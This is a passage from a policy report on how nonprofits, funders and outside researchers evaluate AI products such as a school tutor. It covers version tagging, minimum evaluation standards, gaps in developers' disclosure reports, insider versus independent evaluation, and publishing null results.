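To trace a change in the model through to exam marks, the tutor's team has to join records that different people collect. The app's event log lists what each student did and when. Every entry needs a student code and a tag for the tutor version that replied. Survey answers and exam marks need the same student code. A random code is safer than a name, and the school can keep the list that matches codes to students. Families also have to consent before the school shares any marks.

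In this invented example, a lottery in February moved half of the students to version 13, which gives fuller answers, and left the others on version 12.

| Student | Version | Sessions a week | Problems tried before asking for help | June mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A41 | 12 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 52 |
| B07 | 12 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 58 |
| C88 | 12 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 64 |
| D15 | 13 | 3 | 2 of 10 | 50 |
| E62 | 13 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 51 |
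| F30 | 13 | 5 | 4 of 10 | 55 |

Students on version 13 averaged four tutor sessions a week, against two for the other students. They tried half as many problems before asking for help and scored 52 marks in June, against 58. A real comparison would need hundreds of students, but the calculation would be the same.

Without the version column, the team could not tell whether version 13 changed anything. It would have data on six students, who average three sessions a week and 55 marks. The team could still check whether students who use the tutor more get better marks, but the result would mislead, because sessions and marks are almost unrelated across all six students even though, within each version, the students who used the tutor more scored higher.

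The tag has to cover the whole AI system, including the prompt, retrieval settings and filters. The team also needs the lottery, because without it they would be comparing autumn results with spring results.

It is better to ask for consent before the lottery. Families who refuse will then be spread about evenly between the versions, so the comparison stays fair, although its result may not apply to them. If the team waits until June, families who disliked version 13 may refuse more often, and the remaining groups would then no longer be alike.

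### What implementers told IDinsight

Small teams rarely have such tidy records. IDinsight interviewed organisations that build AI for health, justice and public services, and found that they tend to start with whatever worries them most, which often isn't model scores.

RightWalk Foundation started by asking whether anyone would want its product, an AI agent that helps people use a government apprenticeship portal. The team checked whether people engaged with the agent and got through the process more easily before looking for the cheapest model. Cliniva, which provides primary health care for women, built a WhatsApp chatbot that worked well enough and took it straight to users for their reactions. Other teams began with safety, asking what harm their tool could do if it behaved unexpectedly. IDinsight concludes that the Playbook should let teams start from their most pressing uncertainty.

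That is sensible when mistakes do little harm, as with a confusing reply about an apprenticeship. But a health chatbot should pass a basic safety test before any patient tries it, even if the team's main doubt is whether patients will like it. Most of the teams ran some checks on the model alongside their other work.

The teams also didn't separate product evaluation from user evaluation as clearly as the Playbook does. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms go away, and treats both as measures of the entire service. These measures help the team notice a problem, but it would still need more detailed records to find the cause, because patients may stop taking a medicine when the advice is unclear, they distrust the chatbot, or the pharmacy runs out.

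In medicine and law, teams relied heavily on experts despite the cost. Intelehealth, which provides remote care where there is no doctor nearby, had physicians review most of the diagnoses and treatments its AI suggested. It is starting to use LLM judges trained on those reviews. It also treats how much doctors edit as a sign of quality, though a tired doctor may edit less regardless of quality. At Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts, legal experts assemble the examples that define a correct output. Without them, engineers often don't know what to aim for.

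Few of these organisations can wait years for an outcome, so they use measures from earlier in their theory of change. Intelehealth tracks consultation time and diagnostic accuracy. Adalat AI treats higher productivity as a proxy for better justice, which is plausible only if courts use the time they save to hear more cases.

The eleven organisations IDinsight thanks for their help agreed to discuss their evaluations, so they may well be more careful than most. Their accounts are good evidence that the four levels don't match how small teams work day to day, but they don't show that starting elsewhere leads to better products.

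### Minimum standards and what funders pay for

A small nonprofit can meet the Playbook's minimum for each of the first three levels. The minimum for Level 3 is one measure of behaviour, a short survey and a small check outside the app. For the tutor, that could mean counting the problems students try before asking for help, asking them two questions about confidence, and having a teacher mark a sample of their classwork.

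Level 4 requires at least an impact evaluation with version control, cost data, and enough people to measure the main outcomes, including for subgroups such as girls or rural users. If every student uses the tutor and half of them are girls, detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations among girls alone requires about 784 students per group, twice the 392 needed to detect the same gain among all students. If only 30% of students use the tutor, that rises to more than 8,700 per group.

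A funder that demanded all four minimums from every grantee would therefore receive many trials too small to detect an effect. It would do better to require the first three and pay for the fourth when a product is about to expand. According to the Center for Global Development, the specialists who met in London also hoped minimum standards would help governments set expectations when they buy AI products. For example, a ministry could ask rival tutoring companies for results from the same unassisted test instead of letting each choose which figures to report.

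Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* asks funders to pay for four things:

- Shared standards, including benchmarks for particular sectors such as health and education.
- A services industry that helps nonprofits choose metrics, monitor their products and publish results. Project Tech4Dev and IDinsight already lend organisations part-time technical staff, and groups such as Tattle and Karya can create test datasets.
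- Open-source software for the most time-consuming tasks. The Agency Fund and IDinsight have built Evidential, which automates A/B tests, and Project Tech4Dev is building a platform that tracks chatbot versions and performance.
- Research on open questions, such as whether credible surrogates can make impact evaluations faster and how to evaluate models in languages with little online text.

The proposal comes from a group that includes evaluators and builders, some of whom would probably receive the money. Even so, the case for shared software is strong. Almost every nonprofit with a chatbot needs an event log and version tags, and it would be wasteful for fifty of them to each pay an engineer to build the same thing. Shared benchmarks would save less, because each team would still need a golden dataset of its own users' questions.

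### What developers and outside researchers report

Nonprofits that build on foundation models depend on what the models' developers disclose. Anka Reuel and colleagues first released *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* in November 2025 and revised it for a 2026 conference. The revised version covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outside researchers. Annotators scored each report on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

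| Topic | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

(Outside evaluations outnumber the sources because one source can test many models.)

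The two averages exaggerate the difference in quality because a developer's report scores 0 on every topic it omits, while an outside paper about bias isn't marked down for leaving out carbon emissions. The study's figures imply that release reports averaged about 1.7 on the topics they covered. Much of the gap therefore comes from omitted topics, though 1.7 is still well below 2.64.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps that developers leave. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity it used for training or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. In ten interviews with model developers, one developer said that evaluations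 often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

The study deliberately excludes effects on people and society, although its title could suggest that it covers social outcomes. Most of its topics are properties of a model or of how a company made it. It scores reports on how fully they describe an evaluation, not on how good the evaluation was. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven topics without knowing whether its model had helped any students learn.

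Other work suggests that disclosure about real-world effects is also poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that the impact of models after release was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The 2025 index added new indicators and new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive.

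Even ordinary benchmark results often lack basic details. *Evaluation Cards*, a website from EvalEval (the research coalition behind the study by Reuel and colleagues), collects published scores and finds that 78% omit at least one setting needed to rerun the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to state what they measured, how they measured it, why that method suits the purpose, and the context of use. The tutor's engineer could give the economist the same information in half a page.

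### Insiders and outsiders

A developer's own staff can evaluate its product quickly because they have the logs and know what changed recently. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, describes internal evaluations as currently more mature and robust than independent ones, but warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently and often don't publish what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, describing the usual practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

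Opening everything to outsiders can also weaken evaluation. NTIA notes that pressure to accept external scrutiny may discourage firms from examining themselves rigorously. An engineer who expects a journalist to read every test result may stop running the tests most likely to fail. It makes sense for insiders to handle the weekly decisions and for outsiders to take part when the organisation wants to convince a funder or the public that its product improves lives.

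*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to combine the two at companies that build the most advanced models. Independent evaluators would get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. The company could see the report before publication and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. The evaluators would publish at least quarterly, and the company would respond with a plan.

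Charnock and colleagues address the safety of AI inside these companies rather than whether products help their users, but the same terms would suit the tutor. A university team could receive the event log with student codes and version tags. The nonprofit could remove anything that identifies a child, but it could not remove exam results because they were disappointing.

Pre-registration guards against choosing the main result after seeing the data. Evaluators publicly record the main outcome, sample size and planned analysis before they see any results. Suppose the tutor has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, such as confidence, attendance and quiz scores. There is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. An insider or outsider who is free to choose the headline afterwards could report that one in good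 faith. The registration of the FarmerChat trial lists income as a secondary outcome, so readers can tell if a later report presents it as the main result.

Outsiders can also do the analysis while insiders run the product, as in the later trial of Penda Health's AI Consult, which OpenAI did not help to design or analyse. The trial's findings were similar to those of the earlier study, which OpenAI had funded and helped to analyse. This similarity makes the earlier study more credible, even though Penda's own staff used the tool in both.

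Independent evaluators don't help much if they ask a weak question. The rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rightly covers whether there is evidence that a system's positive impacts outweigh its negative ones. But its ratings refer to "anticipated" impacts, so a team with a persuasive forecast might do well before anyone has measured an outcome. Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for their next contract. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still seeking expert advice on independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models.

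Publishing null results matters as much as who does the analysis. Suppose 100 teams run trials and 20 of their products work. Trials with 80% power would detect 16 of them, and about 2 of the other 80 would show a significant gain by chance. If only those 18 teams publish, a funder will read about 18 successes and no failures, and may conclude that AI products nearly always work. The funder can prevent this by paying the evaluators directly and withholding the last instalment of the grant until the results are published, whether or not they are positive.
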